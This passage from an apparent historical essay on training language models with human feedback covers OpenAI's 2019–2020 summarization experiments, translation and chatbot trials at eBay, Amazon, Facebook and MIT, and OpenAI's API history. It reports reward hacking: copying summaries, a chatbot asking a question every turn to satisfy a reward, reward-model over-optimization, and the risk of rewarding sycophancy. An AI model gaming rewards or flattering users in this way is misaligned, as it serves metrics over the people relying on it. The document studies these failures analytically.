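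For the happy mood, Ziegler and colleagues trained a second policy to satisfy an automatic measure, a classifier that had learned to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 human choices 77% of the time. A happy story differs from a satisfied customer's review, and the human choices reflected that difference better than the classifier did. Of the 2019 results, this one best supports their claim that human judgment can replace a formula.

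The other two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each used 60,000 choices by labelers. Labelers preferred the trained policy's summary to the human-written reference summary for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Ziegler and colleagues call this "worrisome", since a model of this size was unlikely to write that much better than people. The same labelers also preferred the first three sentences of the source, which can be copied without any training, to the policy's summary, by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

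The policy had learned to do something very similar. The table shows how often each model's sentences were exact copies from the source, and how many of 30 summaries were accurate.

| Model | Copied sentences, Reddit | Copied sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 4% | 8% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate reference summaries | 3% | 16% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
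| Trained on human choices | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained to imitate, then on human choices | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

A summary counted as accurate if the source supported every statement in it. The authors judged only this result themselves, because they were uneasy about publishing scores they had given their own models. The samples are small, so a result of 26 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate between about 70% and 95%. But the differences between the models are large, and accuracy rises with copying. A sentence copied whole from an article usually stays true, whereas the models that paraphrased often swapped names or merged two sentences into a false one.

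A summary can be accurate in this sense without covering what matters. Ziegler and colleagues call their models "smart copiers" because the models chose which sentences to copy. The fine-tuned model began its summary with the post's first three words 28% of the time, but almost never when the post opened with "hi" or "okay". GPT-2 without further training also skipped such openings, so the fine-tuned model may not have learned this from the labelers.

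### Why labelers chose the copies

Ziegler and colleagues attribute the copying partly to their instructions, which told labelers to reject summaries containing information that was not in the text but did not mention copying. When the starting model happened to copy a sentence, the result was accurate, so labelers chose it and training made copying more frequent. Following the instructions does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the reference summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues read those summaries themselves and thought they were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. OpenAI's post on the experiments adds that labelers wanted to work fast, and that choosing whichever summary copies from the source is very fast.

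Agreement rates give some support to the idea that labelers had a standard of their own. On a sample of Reddit posts, two authors picked the same one of four summaries 61% of the time, and chance alone would give 25%. Two labelers agreed 46% of the time, but an author and a labeler only 38%. For happy continuations the order was different: two labelers agreed 38% of the time, and an author and a labeler 44%. Labelers who try to apply the authors' standard and make random mistakes should agree with the authors more than with each other, as they did on mood. On summaries they agreed more with each other. The margins of error are up to five points, and the sample contained only outputs of the untrained model, which seldom copied, so this is a hint and no more. (The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between authors and labelers, but the appendix, which describes the sampling, assigns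 those two figures to pairs of labelers.)

Some readers might have sided with the labelers. An accurate extract is safer to rely on than a fluent summary that may be wrong, and the instructions asked for accuracy. The experiment could not settle who was right, because nobody in it needed the summaries for anything. It did show that a model can have a 96% win rate and still produce a result the researchers considered poor. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labelers who trained it. A high score shows that the model satisfies those labelers, even where they take shortcuts in judging.

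During work on the happy continuations, a coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy was trained to write what labelers liked least. Normally this would have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the text stayed natural. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening passage. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the mistake only after training had finished.

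"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a single reward for both mood and offensive content, so one sign error reversed both. Labelers could choose the best of four continuations, but they had no way to report that all four were obscene. The paper suggests giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord that workers in Toyota's factories can pull to stop the production line.

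### A harder dataset and closer supervision in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues kept to summarization, but they dropped news articles from training and used only Reddit posts, which often include a short summary by the poster marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). Simple copying did badly on Reddit posts, but in their trials with news, labelers preferred an article's first three sentences to the reference summary, which left little room to show that another method was better.

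Stiennon and colleagues chose the task for its difficulty, and they never claim that Reddit users needed the summaries. Posts in the dataset are at most 512 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so most take a couple of minutes to read. About two-thirds come from relationship forums. The researchers filtered out posts on certain topics, including suicide and graphic sex. Someone who writes about suicide may need something other than a faithful summary, so the filter removed some of the posts whose summaries would have been hardest to make both useful and safe.

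They also changed how they dealt with labelers. In 2019 OpenAI had sent its questions to Scale AI, a labeling company, which passed them to freelancers and returned answers within about half an hour, while the policy was still training. Scale checked the freelancers by mixing in questions to which trusted labelers had already agreed on the answer. OpenAI often discovered a drop in quality only after the training run was over. In 2020 the researchers did many comparisons themselves before writing the instructions, and hired people whom they could supervise directly:

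- New labelers went through paid training, in which they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed.
- OpenAI paid by the hour, however many summaries a person judged, so rushing earned nothing extra.
- Before seeing the post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities that a person who had already read the post would overlook.
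- Researchers answered questions in a shared chat room and discussed disagreements in video calls. They dismissed the labelers who performed worst.

On one set of comparisons, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. These rates are not directly comparable with those of 2019, because choosing between two summaries makes chance agreement 50%. But in 2019 labelers had agreed with authors far less often than authors agreed with each other, and by 2020 that gap had closed.

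Labelers also rated copying differently in the two studies. In 2019 they preferred a Reddit post's first three sentences to the reference summary 97% of the time, but in 2020 labelers rated such extracts poorly. Stiennon and colleagues had removed very short and very long reference summaries, which accounts for some of the difference, but the reversal is so large that supervision of the labelers probably mattered too.

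It is harder to tell how much supervision improved the policy, because Stiennon and colleagues also used larger models and started from one that already imitated reference summaries. In the 2019 experiments, a policy with such a start copied only 6% of its sentences on Reddit, even with the old labelers. Stiennon and colleagues also found that leaving out the choices of the less reliable labelers did not make the reward model more accurate. Close supervision also limits what the results can show. Labelers kept their jobs by agreeing with the researchers, so high agreement shows that they had learned OpenAI's idea of a good summary, which an independent group of readers might not have shared.

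### What labelers rewarded in a summary

The final dataset contains 64,832 comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate reference summaries reached 43%. If choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, these two rates imply that the small model would beat the large one in about two-thirds of direct comparisons. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback to the reference summaries about 70% of the time.

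Part of this advantage came from length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the limit of 48 tokens. Stiennon and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a formula that predicts each choice based on which models wrote the summaries and the logarithm of the ratio of the summaries' lengths. When they used it to estimate results for summaries of equal length, the larger model's win rate fell from 70% to 65%. Length also explained about a third of its advantage over a model of the same size trained only to imitate. The correction is fair for readers who are skimming a long page, but less so for those who want as much of the story as possible, because they benefit from the extra words.

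OpenAI defined a good summary in its instructions to labelers. It told them to give most weight to whether the summary captured the essence of the post, and then to its clarity, its accuracy, and whether it served the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice. Accuracy was only third on the list, and the instructions considered the writer's purpose but not what a reader might want the summary for.

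Stiennon and colleagues give one example in which these criteria conflict. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 writes that she dreads shopping for a wedding dress, fears she will cry and offend her future mother-in-law, and has trouble with her bridesmaids. One summary mentions the dresses and the bridal party but adds doubts about trying on dresses that she never expressed. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the post, mentioning only that she expects to cry and offend her future mother-in-law. Four labelers chose the first summary and three the second. The researchers picked this case because it was difficult, so it does not show how often labelers preferred the less accurate summary. When they do, the reward model is trained to score that summary higher, with no information about why they preferred it.

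When labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, the feedback-trained models improved on every quality, and most on coverage of the important points. Of the larger model's summaries, 45% received a perfect overall score, compared with 23% of the reference summaries. Labelers still found some of the model's summaries inaccurate.

### News articles and the quality of the references

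Stiennon and colleagues then gave the Reddit-trained models CNN and *Daily Mail* articles without any further training. The larger model's summaries averaged 5.25 on the seven-point scale. Summaries from a model of the same size trained on news summaries averaged 5.40, and the reference summaries averaged 5.54, but both sets were much longer. According to OpenAI's post, the Reddit-trained model scored higher than the references after accounting for length. The labelers' preferences therefore applied beyond relationship advice, which matters to anyone hoping to use one set of comparisons for several purposes.

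An article's first three sentences beat all of these, with an average of 6.23. Stiennon and colleagues suspected an error and read a sample of 143 comparisons themselves. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the three sentences at least three points higher than the reference summary. Thirteen of those 20 reference summaries left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article, probably because the references were highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

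In 2019 several of the same people had trusted their own view that the reference summaries were better. For news articles, at least, the labelers may have been partly right then too, and Ziegler and colleagues may have been partly mistaken about the mismatch they regretted. The 2020 team could find this out because a reader can check a summary against a short article in a minute or two. For longer or more technical texts, a disagreement between researchers and labelers would take much more work to resolve.

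### How far a policy can follow the reward model

The some 65,000 comparisons used to train the reward model cover only a tiny part of what a policy could write. To find out how long the model's scores remain useful, Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of it, using KL penalties of different strengths. Labelers then compared the policies' summaries with reference summaries. With a strong penalty, the policies improved on the starting model. As the penalty weakened, the reward model predicted further gains, but labelers liked the summaries less. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

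Over-optimization exploits the reward model's mistakes, and the researchers found some of these mistakes. They added the question "What should I do?" to summaries of posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the version with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time, probably because so many of its training posts were requests for advice. A policy optimized strongly enough against this reward model would start ending its summaries with questions. Both reward models also undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. When a labeler had made such an edit, other people preferred the new version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time.

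The final 6.7-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 14, so a typical summary was about a million times as probable under it as under the starting model (e^14 is roughly 1.2 million). With β = 0.05, the penalty was 0.7. The researchers print samples from a policy with a divergence of 250 to show what over-optimized text looks like.

Automatic scores have the same weakness, more severely. When Stiennon and colleagues picked summaries for a high ROUGE score, the quality, as judged by people, peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model. Learning from people was therefore an improvement on existing practice. But nothing in training shows that the peak has passed. The researchers found it by asking labelers, and a company that kept training a product on feedback would have to keep paying labelers to check.

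### The cost argument, three years on

The larger model took about 320 GPU-days, compared with one GPU-day on a slower processor for an Atari game in 2017. Even if the thousands of hours of labeling came to only 2,000, each comparison took nearly two minutes on average, up from three to five seconds. Judging text well was slow and needed trained people, so the 2017 estimate of $36 for labor was no longer a useful guide to labeling costs.

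OpenAI made a different economic argument in 2020. A small model trained with human feedback could beat a much larger one trained without it, so feedback was a cheaper way than size to get high quality "on specific tasks". The phrase suggests that the researchers had in mind a separate model for each task, trained on its own comparisons. A single assistant for every request would spread the cost of labeling over all its uses. Stiennon and colleagues come near this idea in one sentence, suggesting that training a model to predict feedback across many tasks might reduce the amount needed for each.

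The researchers did not test whether the money would have been better spent having labelers use the same hours to write excellent summaries for a model to imitate. They say this comparison was too expensive. Their imitation models were trained on summaries written by Reddit users, with no data that reflected the labelers' taste. Some of the labelers' preference for the feedback-trained models may therefore have come from better data rather than from reinforcement learning.

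### What a win rate says about a product

A win rate is useful for comparing training methods, or for choosing between two models for a fixed summarizing job. It is quick to measure, uses the same inputs for every model, and reflects qualities that a formula misses. But it depends on what the model is compared with. The reference summaries were a line or two that people had added to their own posts, with varying care. OpenAI warns that its models had probably not reached human level, because people can write better summaries than these.

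The setting also differs from any product in ways that a higher win rate would not fix. Labelers judged one text at a time and did not return to it later, and their pay did not depend on whether it helped anyone. A customer who relied on a misleading summary might find out the next day and stop using the service. Labelers also had the full post in front of them when they chose, whereas people who use a summary usually haven't read the original, so they can't see what is missing or wrong.

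Nobody in these experiments asked for anything, either. The task was the same for every post, so the policy never had to work out what a person wanted, ask a question, or refuse. It also had no later reply in which to make up for a poor summary. Ziegler and colleagues had argued that dialogue needs human feedback because its goal depends on the person taking part, but none of the three sets of experiments included such a person. The measure could detect a preference for long or copied text within a single output, but not a system that people enjoy talking to and that serves them badly over several weeks.

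Researchers still use the Reddit task, often without human labelers. In *Balancing the Budget* (2025), GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, chose between a trained model's summary and the reference for 500 posts. Its instructions were to prefer the summary that best covers the important points without irrelevant details, and they did not mention the purpose of the post. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) follows the same procedure with GPT-4 as the judge. The resulting win rate measures how often another language model chooses the trained model's summary. It is cheaper to measure than the 2020 version, but it is a less direct test of whether the summary would serve the people who might use it.

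## Trials of human feedback in translation and chat products by other groups

OpenAI's labelers had no use for the summaries they judged. Between 2017 and 2019, other groups worked closer to customers, training translation systems and chatbots on feedback from eBay shoppers, people talking to Amazon's Alexa, and workers hired to chat. The OpenAI researchers knew about much of this work, since Ziegler and colleagues cite the eBay trial and three of the dialogue studies in their introduction. These trials are a good guide to the commercial uses an informed researcher could have foreseen.

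### Star ratings and searches on eBay

eBay translates product titles for shoppers who use the site in another language. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used shoppers' behavior to improve translations from English into Spanish. Earlier studies of translation had only simulated such feedback. The team worked from recorded data, because a company would want to check a retrained system before customers saw its translations.

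Shoppers gave explicit feedback through star ratings. When a shopper moved the mouse over a translated title, the original appeared with a request to rate the translation from one to five stars. Shoppers gave about 148,000 ratings to 69,412 titles, and more than half of the titles averaged five stars. Three bilingual annotators then rated 1,000 of the titles. Their ratings did not correlate with the shoppers', and the annotators agreed little with each other. For one listing of bush beans, shoppers gave the translation one star and the annotators gave it an average of 4.66. Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspect that the picture, the product or the whole transaction influenced some ratings.

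Training directly on the star ratings did not improve the translations. The starting model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations, and one training method gave 28.2 whether the ratings were real or randomly shuffled. Another method added a reward model that predicted the ratings. The predicted ratings rose but BLEU did not, and the translations needed more edits than before, because the reward model overrated translations with serious faults. This resembles the over-optimization that Stiennon and colleagues measured two years later, although the evidence here came from automatic scores rather than human judgments.

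Implicit feedback came from searches. When a shopper searches for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock), eBay translates the query into English, finds matching products and translates their titles into Spanish, possibly rendering "lock" as "cerradura". If the shopper clicks on a translated title, the product was probably relevant, and the query contains the word the shopper would have used for it. Kreutzer and colleagues collected about 164,000 of these cases and rewarded the model for each word in its translation that matched the query.

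| Training | BLEU | Query words found in the title |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 46% |
| Trained to reproduce translations from eBay's records | 34.4 | 63% |
| The same, with a reward for matching the query | 34.5 | 68% |

Almost all of the improvement in BLEU came from training the model on more product titles, which required no feedback. For the same reason, a model trained only on five-star translations did no better than one trained on a random selection of the same size. The reward for matching the query raised the share of query words found by about five points. This helps shoppers who scan a page for the word they typed, but it is a narrow measure of quality. Kreutzer and colleagues note that with this reward alone, the model would learn to write titles containing only the query. They planned to use the method in production and update the model regularly from shoppers'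 behavior.

Web companies already learned from clicks. Kreutzer and colleagues describe clicks on displayed ads as the standard training signal in online advertising, and search ranking is an older example. If someone skips the first two results and clicks the third, a search engine can record a preference for the third over the other two and adjust its ranking. Nobody has to pay a labeler, and the choice comes from the person who wants the answer. But people tend to click on whatever is near the top, and a catchy title can draw clicks to a poor page, which is the click-bait problem that Stiennon and colleagues raised in 2020. Companies had long trained on users' behavior, but mostly to sort things that people had written, and Kreutzer and colleagues applied the method to text that a machine writes.

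### Chatbots for Alexa users

In September 2016, Amazon announced the Alexa Prize, a competition for university teams to build "socialbots" that could chat about popular topics such as films, sports and politics. Amazon let its Alexa customers talk to the bots. According to *Conversational AI* (2018), an overview of the first year, the long-term goal was a 20-minute conversation. That goal makes more sense for a product meant to keep people company than for an assistant, since someone who gets a good answer in ten seconds has no reason to keep talking.

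*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the University of Montreal's entry. It combined 22 programs, some with fixed templates and some with neural networks, which each proposed a reply. A policy trained to choose replies rather than write them then picked one. Paid workers rated 199,678 proposed replies on a five-point scale from very poor to excellent. Alexa users could also score a whole conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended, which gave the team 4,340 scored conversations.

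*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) reports three live tests from the summer of 2017, in which each Alexa user got one of the policies at random. The table shows the average user scores for four of the policies. One was a fixed rule that used Amazon's question-answering service when it had an answer and a template chatbot otherwise. The other three were first trained on the paid ratings, and two of those were then trained further.

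| Policy | 29 July–6 August | 6–15 August | 15–21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, no training | 2.86 | not tested | not tested |
| Paid ratings only | 2.80 | not tested | not tested |
| Further training on users' scores | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |
| Further training in simulated conversations | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |

The average for all teams in the semi-finals was 2.92. Serban and colleagues most emphasise the score of 3.15 from the first test, in which that policy did significantly better than every other. But the same policy came second in the next test and was level in the last. With about 200 scores per policy, the margin of error in the first test was around 0.2 points. The audience was also changing, as the school holidays ended and more users had tried other teams' bots. The tests do not show which kind of further training was better.

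The policy trained on paid ratings averaged 2.63 per reply on paid ratings the team had held back, while the fixed rule averaged 2.25. Alexa users scored the trained policy 2.80 and the fixed rule 2.86, so they showed no sign of enjoying its conversations more, even though paid workers clearly preferred its replies. The scales are different because the workers rated single replies and the users rated whole conversations. Serban and colleagues give this difference as the main weakness of paid ratings. A political joke, for example, may please a user for one turn but lead to a debate that the bot can't keep up with.

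Users' scores measured what the team cared about, but they were hard to learn from. A single misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of a good conversation. Speech recognition errors, the user's mood and other people in the room could also affect it. A model trained to predict the scores did little better than always guessing the average. Scoring was also optional, and users who disliked the bot may have left without giving a score, so the team probably heard too little from them.

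Yi, Goel and colleagues, several of them Amazon employees, used data from the same competition in *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019). They trained a model to write replies using about 370,000 conversations that users had rated highly. For a sample of more than 15,000 conversations, paid workers also answered four yes-or-no questions about whether each reply made sense, was on topic, was interesting, and left them wanting to continue. The workers found 80% of the replies comprehensible but only 16% interesting.

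Yi and colleagues trained evaluators to predict these answers, much as OpenAI trains a reward model. They used the evaluators to pick the best of 15 candidate replies and to adjust the model that wrote them, both without reinforcement learning. Four annotators then rated 250 interactions on a five-point scale. With both changes, average engagement rose from 1.80 to 2.31 and average coherence from 2.34 to 2.55. Adjusting the model alone raised engagement only to 1.87. Yi and colleagues do not report a comparison with unfiltered conversations, so users' scores may have contributed nothing, as the stars did on eBay. They planned to give the evaluators to the competing teams.

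### Learning from what people say next

Both Alexa studies relied on people to fill in a rating. Two other groups tried to learn from the conversation itself. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot at Facebook that was supposed to keep improving after its release. The intended product was a small-talk partner that people would come back to by choice, though in the trial the users were paid crowdworkers. The bot collected its own training data:

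1. A classifier reads the person's latest message and estimates whether they are satisfied. A message such as "What are you talking about?" suggests that they are not.
2. If the person seems satisfied, the system stores their message as an example of what to say at that point in a conversation.
3. If not, the bot apologizes, asks what it should have said, and stores the answer.
4. Developers retrain the bot on all the examples from time to time.

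Hancock and colleagues tested whether the bot could pick a person's actual reply from 20 candidates. With 20,000 ordinary training examples, it was right 30.3% of the time. Adding 60,000 stored messages and 60,000 answers to the bot's question raised this to 39.7%. When they started from all 131,000 ordinary examples, the gain was much smaller, from 44.7% to 46.3%. The answers were about three times as useful as the stored messages, although nearly half could not be used word for word as replies. One person, for instance, told the bot to "answer the question about having children!" Unlike a star rating, such an answer shows the developer what went wrong and how to correct it.

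In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues inferred people's preferences from their conversations with chatbots, without asking them for feedback. The MIT-based team put more than 40 chatbots on a website and recorded 14,232 exchanges over several months. From these records they calculated rewards for signs that a person was enjoying the conversation, such as positive language, longer conversations, more words typed, and laughter, measured by counting each "ha". They also rewarded the chatbots for asking questions, because good listeners do. They then trained new chatbots on the records by reinforcement learning, using a KL penalty to keep each one close to a model already trained on human dialogue.

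Ninety paid workers tried the chatbots and rated them on five seven-point scales, including quality and empathy, so totals could range from 5 to 35. In the main comparison, chatbots trained with the penalty averaged between 14.0 and 14.7, and those trained without it averaged between 10.6 and 11.9. One chatbot trained without the penalty always wrote as much as it could, including "you are so good for you... you are so good". It also asked a question on every turn, which was an easy way to satisfy the rule for asking questions without listening to the user.

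Jaques and colleagues also trained a separate chatbot on each signal. The one trained on users' positive and negative language had the highest total, 15.4, while the one trained on explicit up and down votes reached 13.0. The margins of error for these totals overlap, so the evidence for this ranking is weak. They conclude that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn what people like, since users rarely voted even when instructed to. A more serious limitation, reported in a footnote, is that workers did not rate the trained chatbots' quality any higher than that of the model before reinforcement learning, although the trained chatbots drew more positive reactions.

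All the chatbots trained on people's reactions became more cheerful and supportive. This may be pleasant in small talk, but a chatbot can also be rewarded for cheering people up when they need to hear something unwelcome. None of the five rating scales measured whether a reply was true or good for the person, so the experiment could not detect sycophancy. It does show how a developer with no bad intentions might start to reward it.

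### Paid judgments and users' signals compared

Teams with enough money could buy plenty of human judgments. With Amazon's support, Serban and colleagues bought about 46 ratings of individual replies for every conversation that a user scored. Paid workers also judge every item they are given, including the dull ones, so the data has fewer gaps.

Paid workers did not always agree, either at OpenAI or among eBay's bilingual annotators. A developer can train them to be more consistent, as OpenAI did in 2020, but this requires wages and supervision and does not necessarily bring their labels closer to what customers want.

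A company can't train its customers in the same way. Their signals are almost free and come from people with a real purpose, but each kind of signal in these trials had a fault. Votes were too rare to learn much from. Star ratings were plentiful, but the researchers could learn little from them about the translations. The positive reactions that Jaques and colleagues rewarded were common and free, but training increased them without improving the rated quality of the conversation.

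The eBay searches worked best because shoppers' queries, which were already part of the task, showed what they wanted before they saw any translation. The researchers could then compare the output with the query. Open conversation often has no such statement to check against. Hancock and colleagues came closest to getting one by asking users, but this interrupted the conversation and started a new topic.

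### Where the trials agree and clash with the laboratory experiments

In both bodies of work, a reward was not enough by itself. The MIT team used a KL penalty to keep its chatbots close to ordinary text, as Ziegler and colleagues did with GPT-2, and the eBay team did the same for its model by continuing to train it on existing translations. eBay's star ratings also support the decision by Ziegler and colleagues to replace numbered ratings with comparisons.

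The groups disagree about whether explicit feedback is practical. Jaques and colleagues write that asking people to press a button to show their preferences "does not scale", and cite the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues as an example. This was a reasonable conclusion about people who had come to chat, since voting was an extra chore, but it was wrong about people hired to compare outputs, because a reward model trained on a limited number of their choices can score many more outputs.

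The gains also differed in size. OpenAI's labelers strongly preferred the happy continuations to the starting model's, while workers rated MIT's chatbots no better than the model they started from. GPT-2 was a stronger starting point, but the choice of judges probably mattered too. Ziegler and colleagues used the same labelers for training and evaluation. Jaques and colleagues trained on users' reactions but evaluated with workers' ratings of quality, which is a harder test and closer to how a product would be judged.

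The Montreal result casts the most doubt on the laboratory method, because an improvement in paid workers' ratings disappeared when Alexa users gave the scores. The result comes from a single comparison with a wide margin of error, and the policy could only choose among other programs' replies. Still, OpenAI's experiments up to 2020 had no outside users who could have revealed such a gap.

### The products in view by 2019

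By 2019, companies were already considering products that chat with people and learn from their users. Amazon was testing socialbots on its own customers, Facebook's researchers were planning for a bot's use after release, and eBay had a translation service that could learn from searches. In their introduction, Serban and colleagues mention telephone technical support and online bots that sell clothes, cosmetics, legal advice or therapy. A researcher at OpenAI who read this literature would have found a market for dialogue already described there. OpenAI's 2020 offer to tune its API models on users' feedback also had clear precedents.

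These systems were far weaker than later assistants. The Montreal bot mostly selected replies from ready-made or narrowly trained sources, and paid workers rated 46% of the replies chosen by its basic trained policy as poor or very poor. When a user said they wanted to talk about movies, the best system built by Yi and colleagues replied "what actor". The top-rated chatbot from MIT scored 2.5 out of 7 for quality. None of these groups tried to build one system that would write letters, explain a subject and fix a program on request, and their results gave them little reason to try.

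Some users asked for more than small talk. Serban and colleagues added a program that told short stories because so many Alexa users asked for stories, though they suspected that people had picked up the habit of asking from other teams' bots. Some of Facebook's crowdworkers tried to get answers to questions from the small-talk bot. Hancock and colleagues list this as noise in their data, along with typing errors and misunderstood instructions.

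## OpenAI's API: the launch, the alignment team's role and what customers asked for

OpenAI's researchers had been training systems on human feedback for three years when the company announced its first commercial product, an API, on 11 June 2020. The API was a general-purpose interface: a customer sent a text prompt and the model returned a continuation. Customers could adapt the model to their own task by putting a few examples in the prompt, by supplying a dataset of examples for training, or "by learning from human feedback provided by users or labelers". OpenAI announced this last option about nine months after Ziegler and colleagues first reported trying the method on GPT-2.

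VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the offer in nearly the same words on launch day, so OpenAI probably didn't add it in its September 2020 revision of the announcement.

The June 2020 announcement presents human feedback only as a customization feature that improves performance on specific tasks. Its passages on safety cover measures such as reviewing customers' applications, cutting off abusers and studying bias. They don't mention training on human feedback, although OpenAI's researchers had presented the method as safety work since 2017 and regarded it as a step towards controlling powerful AI.

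### Whether customers ever got the feature

In its later notices to API customers, OpenAI describes training on examples. In *Fine-tuning Beta Release*, a forum post from about July 2021, OpenAI opened fine-tuning of three GPT-3 models to everyone with API access. Customers supplied prompts paired with the completions they wanted. According to the post, this would give better results than a well-written prompt and would save money because prompts could be shorter. The post does not mention ratings or comparisons.

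User feedback came up again in December 2021, when OpenAI released a simpler version of the service. According to AIwire (2021), OpenAI told customers they could "incrementally add data based on user feedback". One customer had raised its share of correct outputs from 83% to 95%, and another had halved its errors by adding new data from its product each week. Users' reactions can help a customer decide which examples to add, but the model still learns by imitating examples and learns nothing from the outputs that users rejected. The new option in OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* (2023) was again supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples.

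Customers could train on preferences from December 2024, four and a half years after the first offer. OpenAI (2024) called the feature Preference Fine-Tuning. A customer uploads pairs of responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The pairs can come from human annotators, from A/B tests (in which different users see different versions) or from another model. The feature uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It starts from the Bradley-Terry formula, but in place of the reward model's score it uses

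β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

This is the KL penalty from the 2019 experiments, now used as a score. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response 20 times as probable as before and the rejected one a twentieth as probable. The scores are then about 0.3 and −0.3, and the formula gives a probability of about 65% that people will choose the preferred response. Training raises this probability for the pairs the customer supplied.

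OpenAI recommended the feature for tasks on which people's tastes differ, such as creative writing and summarization. Rogo AI, an early tester building an assistant for financial analysts, reported that accuracy rose from 75% to over 80%. OpenAI's developer guide, *Direct preference optimization*, also suggests using the feature to give chat messages the right tone. But each example can compare only two versions of the last reply in a conversation, so customers can't directly teach a model that one whole conversation went better than another. Yet in 2019 Ziegler and colleagues gave the length of conversations as one reason for training dialogue on feedback.

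In 2025, OpenAI also let customers train its o4-mini model with reinforcement learning. The reward had to come from a program or from one of OpenAI's own models. A user of the service explains in *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible* that customers could not use human graders or a model they had fine-tuned themselves. This excluded the kind of reward model used in the 2017 to 2020 papers.

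OpenAI is now closing the fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of products due for retirement, the service has been closed to organizations new to fine-tuning since 7 May 2026, and remaining customers will be unable to train new models from 6 January 2027. By then, customers will have been able to tune models on preferences for about two years.

Some customers in the private beta of 2020 may have had individual help that left no public record, but customers of the public service waited until 2024 and then got a different method. Cost may be one reason. Stiennon and colleagues had needed thousands of hours of labeling for one task, and few of the smaller businesses OpenAI hoped to reach could have paid for that. In the meantime, OpenAI tuned one model on its own labelers' judgments and offered it to everyone.

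### The early customers and the reasons for selling

Access began as a free two-month beta for customers whom OpenAI had approved. VentureBeat lists eight companies that tried the API before the launch, and Vanian adds a ninth, Latitude:

- Algolia sells search tools, and Quizlet makes study aids.
- Casetext sells legal research software.
- Reddit was exploring whether the API could help with content moderation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020).
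- Sapling helps customer service staff write replies, and MessageBird carries messages between companies and their customers.
- Koko runs an online emotional support service.
- Replika offers an artificial companion to chat with.
- Latitude makes *AI Dungeon*, a text game in which the model continues the story from whatever the player types.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who were studying misuse, also had access.

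Conversation is central to several of these businesses, and the people who use Koko and Replika may be lonely or distressed. The Next Web listed chatbots first among the products companies could build, ahead of automated news reporting. VentureBeat described dialogues on topics from space travel to history, along with summaries, search, code completion and spreadsheet tables. So OpenAI was already offering dialogue in June 2020, but the models were trained only to predict text, and it had published no experiment that applied human feedback to dialogue.

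OpenAI said it was selling a product partly to help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Sam Altman, its chief executive, compared this to a remark by Walt Disney about making money in order to make more movies. OpenAI also expected to learn from its customers, and wrote that deploying powerful AI safely would be hard and that working with partners would show what problems arise in real use. Altman told Vanian that beating academic benchmarks "was never what we cared about", and that sales would help OpenAI understand how useful its technology was.

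OpenAI had separate reasons for selling access to the models instead of publishing them. The models were too large for most companies to run, and OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not take back a published model.

Vanian's article already contains the commercial argument for a more helpful model. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, said customers would need "no machine learning expertise". Boris Evelson, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said OpenAI's technology would have to be better than its rivals' and easy enough for people who are not technical experts. But a model that only continues text is not easy to use. A customer who types a question may get a list of further questions, because questions often come in lists on web pages. OpenAI concedes in the announcement that success with a few examples depends on the task's complexity.

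### What the rule on open-ended applications meant for chatbots

OpenAI reviewed applications before customers could deploy them. The reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it, how the customer planned to deal with misuse, and how open-ended it was. OpenAI defined open-ended applications as those that let people easily generate large amounts of customizable text from arbitrary prompts, and called them "especially susceptible to misuse". OpenAI may have added this passage in September 2020.

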